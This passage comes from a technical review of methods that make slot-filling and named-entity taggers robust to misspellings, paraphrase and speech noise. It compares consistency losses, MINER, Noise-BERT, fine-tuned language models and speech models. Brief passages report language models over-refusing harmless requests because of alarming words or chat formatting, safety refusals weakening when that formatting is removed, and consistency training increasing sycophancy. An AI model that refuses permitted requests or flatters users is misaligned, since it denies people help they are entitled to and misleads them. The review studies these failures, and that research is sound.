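where the ordinary loss is the cross-entropy on the original sentence and α is a weight. They tried three versions of the second term. One is the squared distance between hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each word before it chooses a label. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of label probabilities is from another. The last is plain cross-entropy on the altered copy, as in augmentation. It never compares the two outputs, but it draws them together by demanding the right answer for both.

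Suppose a tagger gives the "4" these probabilities before and after a misspelling:

| Label | "a booking for 4 people" | "a booking for 4 peple" |
|---|---|---|
| B-people | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B-time | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| O | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The divergence multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one, and adds the results:

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.989 − 0.124 − 0.035 = 0.83.

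Cross-entropy on the altered copy is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. If training raises the altered copy's probabilities to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, the divergence falls to 0.04 and the cross-entropy to 0.22. The divergence therefore approaches zero sooner than the cross-entropy, so the same α gives it less influence late in training.

Namysl and colleagues sum this divergence over all the words of a sentence and call the method stability training. The altered copy needs no labels of its own, because the tagger's output on the original serves as the target. The weakness is that this output may be wrong or, early in training, close to a guess.

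Namysl and colleagues compared stability training with augmentation on the same eight combinations of text representation and dataset, each with three kinds of test noise. Both methods improved on ordinary training in all 24 comparisons. Augmentation scored higher than stability training in 20 of them, and by about one point on average over all 24. For example, with BERT on simulated scanning errors, stability training reached an F1 of 78.2 and augmentation reached 79.3. They set the weights rather arbitrarily, so better settings might close the gap. They suggested combining the two losses but did not try it.

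The divergence also falls if the output on the clean sentence moves towards the output on the altered one. The ordinary loss counteracts this, but not always strongly enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on SNIPS, combining this divergence with character edits lowered clean F1 from 93.9 to 76.3, and combining it with homophones lowered it to 85.1. Cross-entropy on the same altered copies gave 93.7 in both cases. There was no similar drop on Noise-SF, so α needs checking on each dataset, starting with the clean score.

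### Lining up the words

A classifier gives one answer per text, so comparing its answers before and after a paraphrase is simple. A tagger gives one answer per word, and those answers have to line up. Deleting "a" from "find a cheap hotel" shows what happens if they don't:

| Position | Original | Altered copy | Effect of forcing the outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find (O) | find (O) | none |
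| 2 | a (O) | cheap (B-price) | pushes "cheap" towards O |
| 3 | cheap (B-price) | hotel (O) | pushes "hotel" towards B-price |
| 4 | hotel (O) | – | no partner |

Liu and colleagues therefore used only cross-entropy for word deletion, word insertion and synonym replacement, all of which can change the length of a sentence. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it needs only the correct labels for the new sentence.

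When a program deletes or inserts words, it knows which of the remaining words correspond, so a developer could still compare those. Paraphrasing makes this harder because some words may have no counterpart, such as "for" when "a ticket for one" becomes "one ticket". Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* that earlier work on NER with back-translation, which rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back, ignored where the names ended up. A later method, ConNER, compares each name with its counterpart in a translated sentence, but applies only to transfer between languages.

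### Noise inside the network

Altering the numbers that represent the text, rather than the text itself, also keeps the words aligned. Liu and colleagues' LSTM tagger represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers from GloVe, plus some based on its letters. The GloVe part of a seven-word request is thus a grid of seven rows and 300 columns. Token cutoff zeroes whole rows, feature cutoff zeroes whole columns, and dropout zeroes scattered single cells.

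Adversarial training chooses its noise deliberately. The program runs the sentence through the tagger and computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the word vectors, which is the direction that would increase the loss fastest. It then adds a small step in that direction,

noise = ε × g / ‖g‖,

where ε sets the size of the step, and runs the disturbed sentence with the original labels. The tagger thus practises on roughly the worst small disturbance for that sentence at that moment.

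Token cutoff is the method most clearly connected to shortcuts. Blanking out "people" in "a booking for 4 people" forces the tagger to recognise a party size without its usual cue, and blanking out the "4" forces it to label the gap from context. But like word deletion, token cutoff can remove words such as "from" and "to", which encourages the tagger to memorise each city's usual role.

### Results on Noise-SF

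Liu and colleagues trained the LSTM tagger with each source of noise and each form of the loss that applied to it. The F1 scores below are averaged over the five kinds of altered request. Without this training, the tagger averaged 80.5.

| Source of noise | Cross-entropy on the copy | Divergence of labels | Distance of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 83.9 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Homophones | 82.8 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
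| Adversarial steps | 82.9 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
| Token cutoff | 83.5 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Feature cutoff | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Dropout | 81.7 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

Plain cross-entropy did best for every source except dropout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two forms, because α was 1 throughout and their loss values were much smaller than the cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues say that tuning the weights might help. They also used only one form at a time, so the table shows that comparing outputs is a poor substitute for labels, but not whether using both would work better than labels alone.

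With cross-entropy, the recovery rates of the four kinds of internal noise were:

| Source of noise | Typing errors | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Wordiness | Simplification | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 11.4% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 96.7 |
| Token cutoff | 21.0% | 19.0% | 26.0% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 96.5 |
| Feature cutoff | 7.6% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 10.1% | 95.9 |
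| Dropout | 6.7% | 2.2% | 24.7% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 96.0 |

Adversarial steps had the highest rate on paraphrased requests, 32.5%, though the score rose by only 2.5 points, from 88.1 to 90.6. Character edits had lowered the score on these requests. On wordy requests, adversarial steps and token cutoff each raised the score by 2.3 points, more than any of the text recipes did.

Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that editing text changes its meaning abruptly, whereas small changes to the vectors can imitate the gradual shift that a rewording causes. They did not measure how paraphrases move the vectors, and another explanation fits about as well. The adversarial steps may simply have made the tagger better overall, since they also raised its score on clean requests by 0.9 points. Dropout also recovered 24.7%, although it doesn't obviously resemble a paraphrase.

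Combining character edits with token cutoff gave the best average recovery rate, 27.0%, compared with 19.4% for token cutoff alone. Liu and colleagues chose this pair as the best of many based on test set scores, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. On reworded requests, the combinations did about as well as internal noise alone, so character edits seem to have helped mainly with misspellings and misheard words.

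The best method to combine with character edits also depends on the data. On SNIPS, where the noise is generated by a program, adding adversarial steps recovered 46.3% on average, compared with 38.0% for token cutoff. When typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant text occurred together, the better pair raised F1 from 33.0 to 56.6, a large gain, though the tagger still made many errors.

### Why BERT gains so little

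With BERT, the improvement on reworded requests almost disappeared. The untreated tagger averaged 87.5 over paraphrase, wordiness and simplification, and the four kinds of internal noise raised this only to between 87.6 and 87.9. The recovery that adversarial steps produced on paraphrase fell from 32.5% to −1.7%.

Liu and colleagues give the same explanation as for the text recipes, that the training makes BERT's representations less stable. Their table is hard to reconcile with this. For token cutoff, feature cutoff and dropout, the published BERT results come from training on the distance between hidden states, which penalises that instability, and the average effect on reworded requests was slightly positive.

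A direct test would measure, before and after training, the distance between a value's hidden states in an original request and in its paraphrase, such as those of "museum" in two requests for a museum. If the explanation is right, the distance should grow. BERT may also have already learned from its pretraining text most of what it could learn from mild noise. Fixing the remaining errors may then require wordings it has not seen, which zeroing part of a vector does not supply.

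### MINER: penalising what is particular to a name

The methods so far train for stable output under noise. *MINER* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2022) targets memorised names instead. It starts by swapping one mention for another, so that "Berlin is wonderful in the winter" becomes "Iceland is wonderful in the winter". The tagger should keep what the two versions share and discard what is specific to Berlin.

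*MINER* scores every span of up to four words as a possible name, instead of labelling word by word. A whole name then has a single representation, which avoids the alignment problem even when the new name is longer. An added layer compresses this representation into a short random vector z. If x₁ is the original sentence and x₂ the version with the other name, the information that z₁ holds about x₁ splits into two parts:

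I(x₁; z₁) = I(z₁; x₂) + I(x₁; z₁ | x₂).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The term I(z₁; x₂) measures the information z₁ shares with the other sentence, such as the context and the general form of a name. The term I(x₁; z₁ | x₂) measures the remaining information in z₁, which is specific to the particular name.

Neither term is easy to calculate, so Wang, Dou and colleagues train on bounds:

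- They increase I(z₁; z₂), which can never exceed I(z₁; x₂) because z₂ is computed from x₂. In practice, the model has to pick out the partner of z₁ from among the representations of other samples.
- They reduce the difference between the distributions of z₁ and z₂. The proof shows that the KL divergence between these is an upper bound on the name-specific information.

The training loss replaces that KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For the "4" in the earlier example it is 0.22, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore not an upper bound on the name-specific information, which has no such limit. Reducing it to zero still makes the two distributions identical, so it serves the same aim.

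The table gives F1 on five test sets with many unseen names. The swaps-only model was trained on the original sentences and an equal number with replaced names, without the two objectives.

| Test set | Untreated | Swaps only | *MINER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT, web comments and tweets | 51.8 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Biomedical terms | 73.8 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| Tweets | 71.6 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CoNLL-2003, misspelled names | 81.8 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
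| CoNLL-2003, names replaced by unseen ones | 64.4 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

The largest gain, 13.6 points in the last row, is on a test set made by swapping names, which is also how the training program alters sentences. On the three sets with naturally unfamiliar names, the gains were 2.7 to 3.7 points, still more than swapping alone achieved. Each objective alone helped on those sets, and both together helped most. F1 fell again when Wang, Dou and colleagues gave either objective too much weight. The main results leave out the ordinary CoNLL-2003 test, so they don't show whether the method lowers F1 on familiar names.

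Wang, Dou and colleagues conclude that the method discourages memorising names, but a model could memorise names and still satisfy both objectives perfectly. If it had memorised "Berlin" and "Iceland" as locations, it could give both the same representation, meaning roughly "location". The objectives penalise information that distinguishes one location from another. The results on unseen names suggest that the model learned to use context or form more, but a better test would use names that the sentence gives an unusual type, such as "Chicago" as a team.

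### Noise-BERT

*Noise-BERT* combines several of these ideas. The model first trains on clean and altered requests to restore hidden slot values and to judge whether a sentence is clean or noisy. It then learns to label with adversarial training and a contrastive loss, which draws the representation of a request towards that of its altered copy and away from those of other requests' altered copies.

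It averaged 83.95 on the five kinds of variation from RADDLE, compared with 82.07 for PSSAT and about 81 for both augmentation and stability training with character edits. Its largest gain over PSSAT was on typing errors, where it scored 71.2 and PSSAT scored 67.7.

It is hard to tell which part is responsible. Removing any single part lowered the average to between 78.1 and 79.7, below every noise-aware method in the comparison, and lowered clean F1 from 96.2 to between 91.4 and 93.2. Yet Liu and colleagues' BERT tagger, which has none of these parts, scored 96.2 on clean requests from the same source. Removing one part should not make the model worse than a tagger with none, so something else probably went wrong in the reduced versions, such as poorly tuned settings. Two of the parts also conflict, since judging noisiness requires the model to represent the noise that the contrastive loss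 encourages it to ignore.

### Fine-tuned language models

Qiang and colleagues brought consistency training to a language model with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA. They fine-tuned it on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, to write out the intent of each request and a label for every numbered word. The full loss has three weighted terms:

total loss = λ₁ × cross-entropy on the original + λ₂ × cross-entropy on the altered copy + λ₃ × Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs.

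The requests were altered by paraphrasing and by substituting synonyms or oronyms, which are words or phrases that sound alike. When "Give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", the model without this training labelled "mi moore" as a person. Oronyms lowered slot F1 the most, from 79.4 to 47.0.

The table shows how much of the relative drop in slot F1 each version of the loss removed. All versions include the cross-entropy on the original input.

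| Alteration | Divergence only | Cross-entropy, one copy per request | Cross-entropy, about 50,000 copies | Divergence and cross-entropy, one copy per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oronyms | 19% | 55% | 51% | 62% |
| Synonyms | 19% | 47% | 53% | 85% |
| Paraphrases | 6% | 45% | 74% | 60% |

The divergence term worked poorly on its own but helped when combined with training on the labels. On average, the full loss removed 69% of the performance drop for slots and 59% for intents, using 3,000 to 6,000 altered copies. Augmentation with about 50,000 copies removed 59% of the drop for slots and 58% for intents.

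These figures are less certain because Qiang and colleagues measured each model's drop from its own clean score, which can make a repair look more effective than it is. They also tuned the three weights for each dataset, which may have favoured the full loss.

Paraphrase was the only case where using more labelled copies gave clearly better slot results. Since paraphrases differ in length, the method averages the output probabilities over the whole response before comparing them. Averaging discards order, so two responses with the same labels in different places can have the same average, and the loss may not penalise the model for swapping the departure city and the destination.

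*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) found no extra benefit from training for the same output once the training data contained plenty of paraphrases. The study used OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA had been trained on a single wording for each task, and it succeeded in 85.6% of trials with that wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

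Further training on 210 paraphrases of ten instructions raised the second figure to 83.6%, whereas the same amount of training on the original wording reached only 50.8%. Adding a KL term gave 81.6%, a change of −2 points (95% interval −7.2 to +3.2). This is inconclusive, as were the results on the original wording and on new phrasings. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases had already made the outputs more alike.

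Robot control is very different from slot filling, but the two studies' results are consistent. Comparing outputs seems to help more when there are only a few altered copies than when there are many varied ones.

### Consistent and wrong

A consistency loss does not use the correct label, so it can be zero when the prediction is wrong. If a tagger gives "4" the same probabilities in "a booking for 4 people" and its misspelled copy, with 0.90 for B-time and 0.05 for the correct label, B-people, the divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 3.0. Similarly, a tagger that labels every word O is perfectly consistent under any rewording but has an F1 of zero.

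Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report this kind of collapse in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained a model that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. With only a consistency loss, it answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they added cross-entropy on the correct answers, the share of paraphrases that changed the model's answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of about three of the 158 questions.

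Consistency is also a poor guide for choosing between models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' consistency across paraphrased benchmark questions with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller models, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

Li, Tan and colleagues checked for one form of this failure by giving the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene. A model that had become stable by ignoring instructions would still complete the original task. After training on paraphrases, the model did this in only 2.8% of trials, against 2.4% before, so it was still following the instructions. Swapping "boston" and "denver" tests a tagger in the same way.

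### When the label should change

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish invariance, where the output should stay the same after a change to the input, from equivariance, where it should change in a corresponding way. Tagging needs both. A misspelling of "people" should leave the label of "4" alone, but other small edits should not:

| Original | Altered | Correct change |
|---|---|---|
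| a table for 4 | a table at 4 | "4" goes from party size to time |
| from boston to denver | to boston from denver | the two cities exchange roles |
| leave at 4 | arrive at 4 | "4" goes from departure time to arrival time |

Each of these edits changes only one or two short words. If random word replacement turns "a table for 4" into "a table at 4", a consistency loss will train the tagger to disregard "for" and "at", the only words that distinguish the two meanings. Pres and colleagues call this "harmful rigidity" and leave open how often it outweighs the gain in robustness. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic if they already tended to agree with the user.

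Oronyms carry the same risk. Training the model to find no name in "give mi moore lite" is right if the speaker wanted more light, but "email mi moore" may well contain a name. Namysl and colleagues limit this risk by keeping their noise mild, on the assumption that a reader can still infer the original label if no more than about 20% of the characters are wrong.

Paraphrases have no such simple limit, and automatic checks miss many changes of meaning. In the robot study, a language model had classified every paraphrase as equivalent to the original instruction. When one of the researchers reviewed 240 of the paraphrases used in testing, 78 (32%) seemed to change the task, though this was a single person's judgement. A consistency loss on pairs whose meanings differ would train a model to ignore real differences.

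Cross-entropy can handle an altered request whose labels have changed if someone supplies the new labels. "A table for 4" and "a table at 4" are then a useful pair because the tagger can fit both only by using the preposition. A divergence can handle changed labels only if the program first rearranges the probabilities, for example by exchanging the two city roles before comparing "from boston to denver" with "to boston from denver".

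## Whether large language models and speech models remove the problem

Most of the repairs so far keep the existing tagger and change how it is trained. A developer can also replace the tagger with a large language model, or with a speech model that takes the audio directly. Both avoid some of the tagger's mistakes, but they still lose accuracy when people reword a request or speak in a noisy room. They also make some mistakes that a tagger cannot make.

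| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trained tagger | fast, and can only return words that are in the request | depends on the names and phrases in its training data |
| Prompt a large language model | needs few labelled requests, or none | often breaks the labelling rules |
| Fine-tune a large language model | comes close to the best taggers on standard tests | may still memorise names, and costs more to run |
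| Use a model that takes audio | can understand words that a recogniser mishears | can return a value that the user never said |

### Prompting a large language model

In 2023, a prompted language model was a poor replacement for a trained tagger. Dong, Zhao and colleagues gave ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, altered requests from RADDLE and compared their F1 with that of PSSAT:

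| System | Clean | Typing errors | Speech errors | Paraphrase | Wordiness | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSSAT | 96.4 | 68.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.1 | 34.3 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 71.4 | 40.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 65.5 |
| ChatGPT, example requests | 68.2 | 65.0 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 73.0 |
| ChatGPT, example values | 74.1 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

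ChatGPT may have scored low on clean requests only because it had not learned the labelling rules. But its score also fell by a larger proportion than PSSAT's when the wording was altered. Without examples, ChatGPT kept 57% of its clean F1 on requests with typing errors and 78% on paraphrases, whereas PSSAT kept 71% and 95%. Dong, Zhao and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's losses on wordy requests to false alarms, in which it marked extra values among the added words.

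Adding example requests with their values to the prompt raised ChatGPT's average score over the five kinds of variation from 55.5 to 65.8. Adding only a list of example values and their types raised it to 67.2. The examples probably helped mainly by showing ChatGPT what each label meant, rather than by exposing it to altered text as augmentation does. The example requests came from altered training data, but the example values were clean and raised the score on typing errors almost as much.

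These gains are somewhat inflated, because the table gives the best of six settings for each kind of example, and the settings were chosen on the same very small test sets. Examples also helped less when several kinds of noise occurred together. On SNIPS requests with three kinds of noise, ChatGPT scored 26.1 without examples and at most 30.7 with them.

### What newer models still lose

Both OpenAI models are several generations old. Tests from 2026 show that newer models tolerate some changes well, though these tests cover tasks other than slot filling. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 open models on identifying the purpose of 500 requests to voice assistants. Putting the requests in lower case had no measurable effect, and removing punctuation had almost none. Swapping neighbouring words at random lowered scores by 2.2 points on average.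 Typing errors did more harm, lowering the scores of all but one of the better models by between 6.9 and 26 points.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as the open models.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, compared spoken and typed wording directly. They took written questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and had a language model rewrite them as people might say them. Five open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, then answered both versions. The relative changes in accuracy were:

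| Change to the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational wording | −7.4% |
| Conversational wording, with fillers such as "um" removed | −7.6% |
| Original wording, with fillers added | −4.4% |
| Wording of a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Spoken wording, compressed as a dictation tool might do it | −24.1% |
| Some letters replaced by neighbouring keys | −5.0% |
| Some words replaced by words that sound alike | −0.4% |

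Adding fillers to a written question did some harm, but removing them from a conversational one brought no improvement. Hu and colleagues conclude that the structure of spoken sentences causes most of the loss. The compressed versions overstate the effect of wording because some changed the question's meaning. When the researchers counted only the questions that a language model classified as unchanged in meaning, the loss fell from 24.1% to 14.9%.

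The gap between spoken and typed input appeared only when the model had to work out and write an answer, not on multiple-choice questions. Slot filling falls between these two tasks, because the model copies values from the request but chooses their labels from a fixed list, so the study's results are not enough to predict how large the gap would be for slot filling.

Typing errors did the most damage in Noise-SF but not in Hu and colleagues' tests, and the share of words affected helps to explain the difference. Accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. It then fell steeply, by 30 to 40 points on one set of mathematics problems when every word contained one. The typing errors in Noise-SF changed more than 60% of the context words, well into the range where the models Hu and colleagues tested also failed.

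Letting a model reason before answering recovered nearly all of the performance lost to typing errors, but did not help with spoken wording. Light fine-tuning did not remove the loss from spoken wording either. However, a language model generated the spoken versions, and real speakers may phrase questions differently.

### Fine-tuning a large language model

A developer with labelled requests can train a language model on them instead of only prompting it. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on four standard NER datasets. The models copied each sentence and put brackets and a label around every name. The table compares their F1 with that of the best encoder-based system for each dataset and with GPT-3, which received examples in its prompt and then checked its own answers:

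| Dataset | Best encoder | Fine-tuned models: average | Fine-tuned models: best | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| OntoNotes | 92.1 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| ACE2005 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 73.6 |
| GENIA, biomedical | 83.8 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 64.4 |

The fine-tuned models matched the best encoder on CoNLL-2003 and came close on OntoNotes. On the other two datasets, which also mark names inside other names, the best of them trailed by 2.5 and 4 points. Each fine-tuned result comes from a single run, so their 0.2-point lead on CoNLL-2003 is not meaningful.

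Prompting was competitive only on CoNLL-2003, where GPT-3 scored less than three points below the fine-tuned average. On GENIA, GPT-3 scored almost 15 points below it. The eight open models also scored far lower with five examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Prompting may be good enough for familiar entity types such as people and places, but it is riskier when labels follow specialised rules, as they often do in slot filling.

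The output format also affects scores. When the models had to give the position of each name as a count of characters, average F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 61.6. Ignoring the positions raised it to 92.4, so the models had found the names but miscounted the characters. A better format has the model mark values inside the request and lets a program work out the positions. A plain list of values would not be enough for "a table for 4 at 4", because it would not show which 4 is the party size.

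Llama 3.1 8B and a BERT-based system took similar amounts of time to train on CoNLL-2003 using the same graphics card, at 2.40 and 2.31 hours respectively. Once trained, however, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its answer needs much more computation per request than an encoder that labels all the words at once.

### Do fine-tuned models memorise names?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on memorised labels, partly because of the symbol test, in which they fine-tuned the models again with the letters A to D in place of labels such as LOC. Average F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell by 0.17 points when the instructions explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when they did not. On a corrected version of the dataset, which is less likely to have been in the models' pretraining data, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02.

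The test shows that the models do not need familiar label names, but it gives little evidence of whether they rely on memorised entity names. The lookup baseline from the CoNLL-2003 competition, which only memorises, would also pass it. If every LOC in the training data became C, the baseline would store "Chicago" as C and still score exactly 59.61. A language model can also learn the new name-label pairs from 14,041 training sentences.

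The test also does not change which names the training and test data share. Taillé and colleagues found that 52% of the mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set also occur in training with the same type. The corrected version changes the labels but not the sentences, so its overlap should be similar. Zhan and colleagues did not score seen and unseen names separately, which would have been a more direct test.

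They also argue that a model that had memorised the names should have done well from a few examples, without fine-tuning. But a model may have memorised that Chicago is a city without having learned that CoNLL-2003 labels the Chicago team as an organisation and "Czech" as miscellaneous. Low scores with five examples could therefore come from not having learned the dataset's labelling rules.

Other evidence, such as the gap between seen and unseen names in Sarkar and colleagues' fine-tuned models, suggests that language models do depend on names. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (Epure and Hennequin, 2021) reports a name-swap test on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Each prompt contained 16 example sentences and asked for names of one type in a tweet or web comment. Averaged over six types, F1 was 61 with the original names,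 73 with well-known names such as "Toronto" and 57 with random letters such as "xgwqicng".

Epure and Hennequin conclude that GPT-2 relied more on names than on context. The 12-point rise with well-known names supports this. The small drop with random letters is harder to interpret, because a string like "xgwqicng" stands out in any sentence. About two thirds of the test sentences contained a name of the requested type, so GPT-2 could often have answered correctly by copying the strangest word.

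Newer and larger models might behave differently, so a developer should run the swap tests on the model they plan to use. Swapping "boston" and "denver" in a request tests a language model as well as it tests a tagger, because the test requires only the input and the output. Rewording needs a separate test, since phrases that sound alike caused many errors in Qiang and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's deletion tests suggest that recent language models still use shortcuts in at least one other task.

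### When prior knowledge overrides the labelling rules

Fine-tuned language models make different errors from encoders. Zhan and colleagues sorted the CoNLL-2003 errors of Llama 3.1 8B and of BERT-MRC, the BERT-based system from the cost comparison:

| Error | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Marked words that were not a name | 11.1% | 25.2% |
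| Set the wrong boundaries | 14.4% | 22.9% |

The two systems had similar F1 scores, so these shares also give a fair idea of the number of errors. Llama missed far fewer names. For example, it found the rugby player Marcello Cuttitta, whom BERT-MRC missed. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's wider knowledge from pretraining. Llama also never returned a name that was absent from the sentence, an error that is a common concern with generative models.

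The same knowledge probably caused many of the type errors. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the labelling rules class "Permian" as miscellaneous because it is used like an adjective. BERT-MRC labelled it correctly, but Llama labelled it as a location, presumably because the Permian is a US oil region. This resembles the error of a tagger that has memorised "Washington" as a place, except that the association comes from pretraining rather than the labelled data.

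Shortcuts learned in pretraining are harder to repair, because a developer can swap or rebalance names in the training requests but cannot remove what the model learned from billions of other sentences. For example, a slot-filling model might label "cambridge" as a city even when it is part of a hotel's name. Stating the labelling rule in the instructions or adding training requests where a name does not have its usual type may help, but the developer should check this on names that did not appear in those requests.

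### The same fault in safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found that models often relied on shortcuts, refusing because of alarming words such as "exploit" or the formatting markers around a chat message. Their method hides each word of a harmful request in turn to measure its effect on the probability of a refusal. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and the model trains on helpful answers to them. The model also trains to refuse harmful requests when it cannot read the formatting markers. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters refused 74% of harmless test requests after ordinary reinforcement learning and 31% after the new method. Removing the formatting lowered the share of harmful requests that the model resisted by 6.5 points after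 ordinary training and by 3.6 after the new method. With the formatting in place, the new method slightly reduced that share, from 99.9% to 97.1%. The model still refused 70% of harmless test requests if it had not trained on the harmless requests, and removing the formatting lowered its resistance to harmful ones by 12.9 points without the training on hidden markers. Liu, Sun and colleagues caution that they addressed only two kinds of shortcut, that scoring single words can miss cues made of several words, and that they tested only open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

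### Models that take audio

Most voice assistants transcribe speech with a recogniser and pass the transcript to a second model. A speech language model takes audio directly, so it avoids the recogniser's mistakes. Choi, Jung and colleagues compared the two designs in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. They tested the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni against the recogniser Whisper large-v3 combined with Qwen2.5-Instruct, a text model of similar size. Both systems learned the task from the same written requests, without recordings.

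The researchers then played the systems spoken commands mixed with the voices of three to seven other people. A lower number of decibels (dB) means more noise, and at 0 dB the background is as loud as the speaker. In each cell, the speech model's score comes first and the score of the recogniser and text model second:

| Test | Correct transcript | Clean audio | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 2.5 dB | 0 dB |
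|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands fully correct, 7B | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 98.3 | 97.7 / 95.5 | 95.3 / 91.9 | 87.8 / 82.9 | 79.1 / 74.4 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| Intents in SLURP, 7B | 91.6 / 91.2 | 86.0 / 82.0 | 81.3 / 75.8 | 74.9 / 68.0 | 59.5 / 50.7 | 46.7 / 38.9 | 33.3 / 26.1 |
| Values in SLURP (F1), 7B | 83.2 / 83.9 | 65.1 / 59.8 | 60.5 / 56.1 | 54.5 / 51.1 | 42.3 / 39.6 | 32.6 / 31.6 | 22.4 / 20.7 |
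| Values in SLURP (F1), 3B | 82.3 / 82.2 | 61.4 / 59.6 | 56.3 / 55.6 | 50.8 / 50.6 | 38.8 / 39.0 | 30.3 / 30.5 | 20.2 / 20.4 |

SLURP is a collection of varied requests to a home assistant. The larger speech model led by 4 to 9 points at recognising what the user wanted done. On values, which matter most in slot filling, it led by 5.3 points on clean audio but only 1 to 2 points in the heaviest noise. The smaller speech model had almost no advantage. Moving from a correct transcript to clean audio lowered the larger speech model's score by 18 points and the competing design's by 24, far more than choosing the better design could recover.

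Some errors did disappear with the speech model. When Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", the text model interpreted it as a request to deactivate the feet, while the speech model correctly lowered the heat. Whisper also transcribed a question about rain on Monday as "Is it going straight on Monday?", but the speech model interpreted the original question correctly.

When a user asked for rap music, the speech model returned "rock", although Whisper had transcribed "rap" correctly. A tagger could not have made this mistake, because the word "rock" was not in the transcript. The error is also hard to catch. An assistant can reject a command to deactivate the feet, but rock is a valid genre, so it would play the wrong music. The model may have returned a value that was common in its training data because the sound was unclear, which would be a form of memorisation. A tester could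 check this by measuring whether common values replace rare ones more often than the reverse.

The speech models were also about 20% faster, taking 0.88 seconds per request compared with 1.11 for the larger pair. The comparison covers only one family of models, each trained once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

How well a speech model copes with unfamiliar data seems to depend on how much audio it has already learned from. Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, trained several systems on scripted call-centre conversations. They then tested them on similar conversations and on real calls, some of which required slots that were not in the training data. These are the F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct values:

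| System | Scripted calls | Real calls, known slots | Real calls, new slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model with correct transcripts | 91.6 | 89.1 | 66.3 |
| Recogniser and the same text model | 78.7 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Small speech model built from similar parts | 79.2 | 55.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 75.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, prompted only | 27.5 | 18.1 | 2.3 |

The small speech model matched the recogniser and text model on scripted calls but fell 9 points behind on real calls and 17 behind on new slots. Testing on scripted calls alone would not have shown this weakness. Qwen2-Audio, which was pretrained on much more audio, beat the recogniser and text model on all three sets, but only after fine-tuning. It is also larger than the other models, so the gain may come from its size rather than from processing the audio directly. GPT-4o wrote the reference labels, with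 only limited human checks.

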